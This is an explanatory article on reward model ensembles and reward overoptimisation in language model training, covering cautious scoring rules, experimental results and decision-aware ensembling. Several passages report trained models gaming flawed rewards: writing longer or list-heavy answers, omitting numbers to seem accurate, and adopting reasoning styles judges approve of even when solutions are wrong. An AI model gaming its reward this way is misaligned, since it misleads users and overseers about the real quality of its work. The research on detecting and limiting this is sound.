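Training a language model can exploit a reward model's errors much more strongly than best-of-n does. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known solution to training with a penalty of strength $\lambda$. The ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's score. If the reward model overrates an answer by 1, training raises that answer's odds against a correctly rated one by an extra factor of $e^{1/\lambda}$. This factor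 is 2.7 when $\lambda$ is 1, but 148 when $\lambda$ is 0.2.

They also prove that if the reward models are independent draws from one recipe, then as the ensemble grows, the trained language model's expected true quality approaches the quality it would have if trained on the recipe's average score. The difference shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of members. If the average score is correct, a large enough ensemble solves the problem. But if all the reward models overrate long answers, the language model learns to write long answers however many members the ensemble has.

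### Two cautious scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the plain average with two more cautious scores. One is the lowest score that any member gives. The other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

$$\text{cautious score} = \frac1M\sum_i r_i - c\,\operatorname{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_M).$$

Here $r_i$ is member $i$'s score, and $c$ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer. The invented scores below illustrate the rules with $c = 1/2$.

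| Answer | True quality | Members' scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6 | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.67 |
| Fools one model | 4 | 13, 4, 4 | 7 | 4 | −2 |
| Fools all three | 3 | 8, 9, 10 | 9 | 8 | 8.67 |

If the search finds only the first two answers, the plain average picks the worse one and both cautious scores pick the better one. If it also finds the third, all three rules pick the worst answer.

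No other rule based only on the members' scores could reliably avoid this. The members could also give scores of 8, 9 and 10 if the answer's true quality were 9. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so no rule can detect a shared error from the scores alone. Detecting one requires outside evidence, such as a person's judgement or a program that checks the answer.

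The two cautious scores also have weaknesses. The lowest score depends entirely on one member, so a single bad reward model can make the search reject good answers. Subtracting the variance can rank an answer lower even when every member scores it higher. Suppose three members score one answer 1, 1 and 1, and another 2, 2 and 8. Every member scores the second answer higher, but with $c = 1/2$ its cautious score is $4 - 8/2 = 0$, compared with 1 for the first. The lowest score never reverses a ranking that all members share.

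### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues needed to know the true quality of a very large number of answers, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement. This model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on those labels with different random seeds. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree.

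With best-of-n and up to 12,500 answers per question, ensembles improved final answer quality by about 30% over a single reward model when labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the plain average still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious scores did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced overoptimisation, and prevented it when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong to prevent it, which noticeably lowered answer quality.

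Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using mostly human judgements as training data. They also varied the ensemble members in a new way. A reward model usually starts as a language model that has already learned from a large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. In most ensembles, the members share the same pretraining and differ only in their later training on people's preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models separately, with different random seeds and different samples of text, and then trained each on the preferences.

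They tested the ensembles on summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the summary chosen with best-of-n to one from the original language model.

| Reward model used to choose the summary | Share preferred |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Average of five with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

Reward models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same answers. Gleave and Irving had suggested this as a reason for their disappointing results. Separate pretraining reduced the overlap, but it takes far more compute than repeating only the last stage of training.

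The ensemble also did not remove the errors that all its members shared. Training an assistant to be helpful raised the share of its answers written as lists to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Training a model to write better summaries roughly doubled their length. When a model was trained for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. All the members rewarded these changes, so their disagreement was of little use for detecting the errors.

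The cautious scores made little difference in these experiments. The plain average was usually the best rule or close to it, and the lowest score generally did worse than the others. The choice of stand-in for human judgement may explain some of the contrast with the earlier study. When a large reward model defines true quality, any mistake it shares with the smaller ones counts as correct, so the experiment can't detect it.

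### Later work on reward models

More recent experiments have found the same limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation (2026)* trained a language model on mathematical word problems, using the combined judgements of several language models as the reward. The reward was smoother than with one judge, and accuracy improved at first. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model had found styles of reasoning that most judges approved of even when the solution was wrong.

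Afrin and Shihab compared several ways of combining five reward models, again on mathematical word problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test questions. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the questions, compared with about 7% for a typical single reward model. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the questions, so averaging still missed much of the possible gain. Choosing by the lowest of the five scores got only one more question right than choosing by the average, as did choosing by a score with a penalty for disagreement. The test was too small to rule out a modest advantage for either method.

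In another of their tests, averaging four reward models reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would. By the formula for correlated members, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.56 between the models' errors.

Developers also want ensembles that need less compute, but reducing compute can make the members more alike. *UMM-RM (2025)* describes ensembles whose members share most of one network and have separate final layers. It cites a comparison in which ensembles protected better against reward hacking when each member instead had its own small set of adjustments throughout the network.

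Other papers change how training uses the uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment (2025)* uses estimates of reward uncertainty when training the language model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF (2026)* replaces the single score with a probability distribution over scores and derives from it how cautious training should be. Deriving the penalty this way is more principled than trying several and keeping the best. But if the distribution comes from reward models that all overrate long answers, it will overrate them too.

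### Better predictions and worse decisions

Users do not always need lower prediction loss. For a driver who wants the fastest route, exact travel times matter only if they change which route is chosen. Suppose routes A and B both take 35 minutes and route C takes 45.

| | Route A | Route B | Route C | Mean squared error | Route chosen | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True time | 35 | 35 | 45 | | | |
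| Model 1 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 225 | A | 35 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 225 | B | 35 |
| Average | 45 | 45 | 40 | 75 | C | 45 |

Averaging cuts the squared error by two thirds but makes the journey ten minutes longer. Each model was badly wrong about a good route that it didn't recommend, so the average is wrong about both good routes. Jensen's inequality applies to squared error because it is convex, but it doesn't apply to travel time, just as it doesn't apply to classification error, because the chosen route changes abruptly when one prediction falls below another.

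In *Model Ensembling for Constrained Optimization*, Globus Harris, Gupta and colleagues study decisions of this kind, such as choosing investments within a budget. Each model predicts relevant quantities, like the return on each share, and recommends the action with the highest predicted payoff. They note that correcting a model's predictions lowers its squared error but doesn't necessarily improve the decisions based on them.

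Following the model that predicts the highest payoff, instead of averaging the predictions, favours models that are too optimistic. Suppose two models each overestimate or underestimate their own payoff by £10, independently and with equal probability, so that each is right on average. If the true payoffs are equal, the higher prediction is £10 too high three quarters of the time and £10 too low one quarter of the time, so it is £5 too high on average. Searching over reward scores creates the same bias.

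Globus-Harris and colleagues remove this bias by correcting each model on the cases where it predicts the highest payoff. In the example, they would lower its predictions there by £5. This can change which model predicts the highest payoff, so they repeat the process. Each correction reduces a model's squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the process must end. The payoff that the ensemble predicts is then approximately what the user receives on average. Following the ensemble is also at least as good, up to a small error, as always following any one of the corrected models. It could still be worse than following one of the original models, because correcting a model can make its decisions worse.

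Their other method avoids that problem and needs only the models' recommendations. It trains one new predictor and corrects it until it is right on average about the payoff of its own decisions and of each model's recommendations. Let $h$ be its predictions, $y$ the true values, $a$ the action it chooses and $a_i$ the action that model $i$ recommends. The payoff of an action is the sum of the amounts it puts into each option, multiplied by their returns, which the dot in the formula stands for. Then, apart from small errors,

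$$\mathbb{E}[a\cdot y] = \mathbb{E}[a\cdot h] \ge \mathbb{E}[a_i\cdot h] = \mathbb{E}[a_i\cdot y].$$

The two equalities follow from the corrections, and the inequality holds because the predictor chooses the action with the highest predicted payoff. Its decisions are therefore at least as good on average as any original model's.

Both methods need cases with known outcomes to make the corrections, and the proofs apply only if new cases come from the same distribution. An investor who made the corrections using data from calm years could still get a much lower return in a crash than the ensemble predicted.
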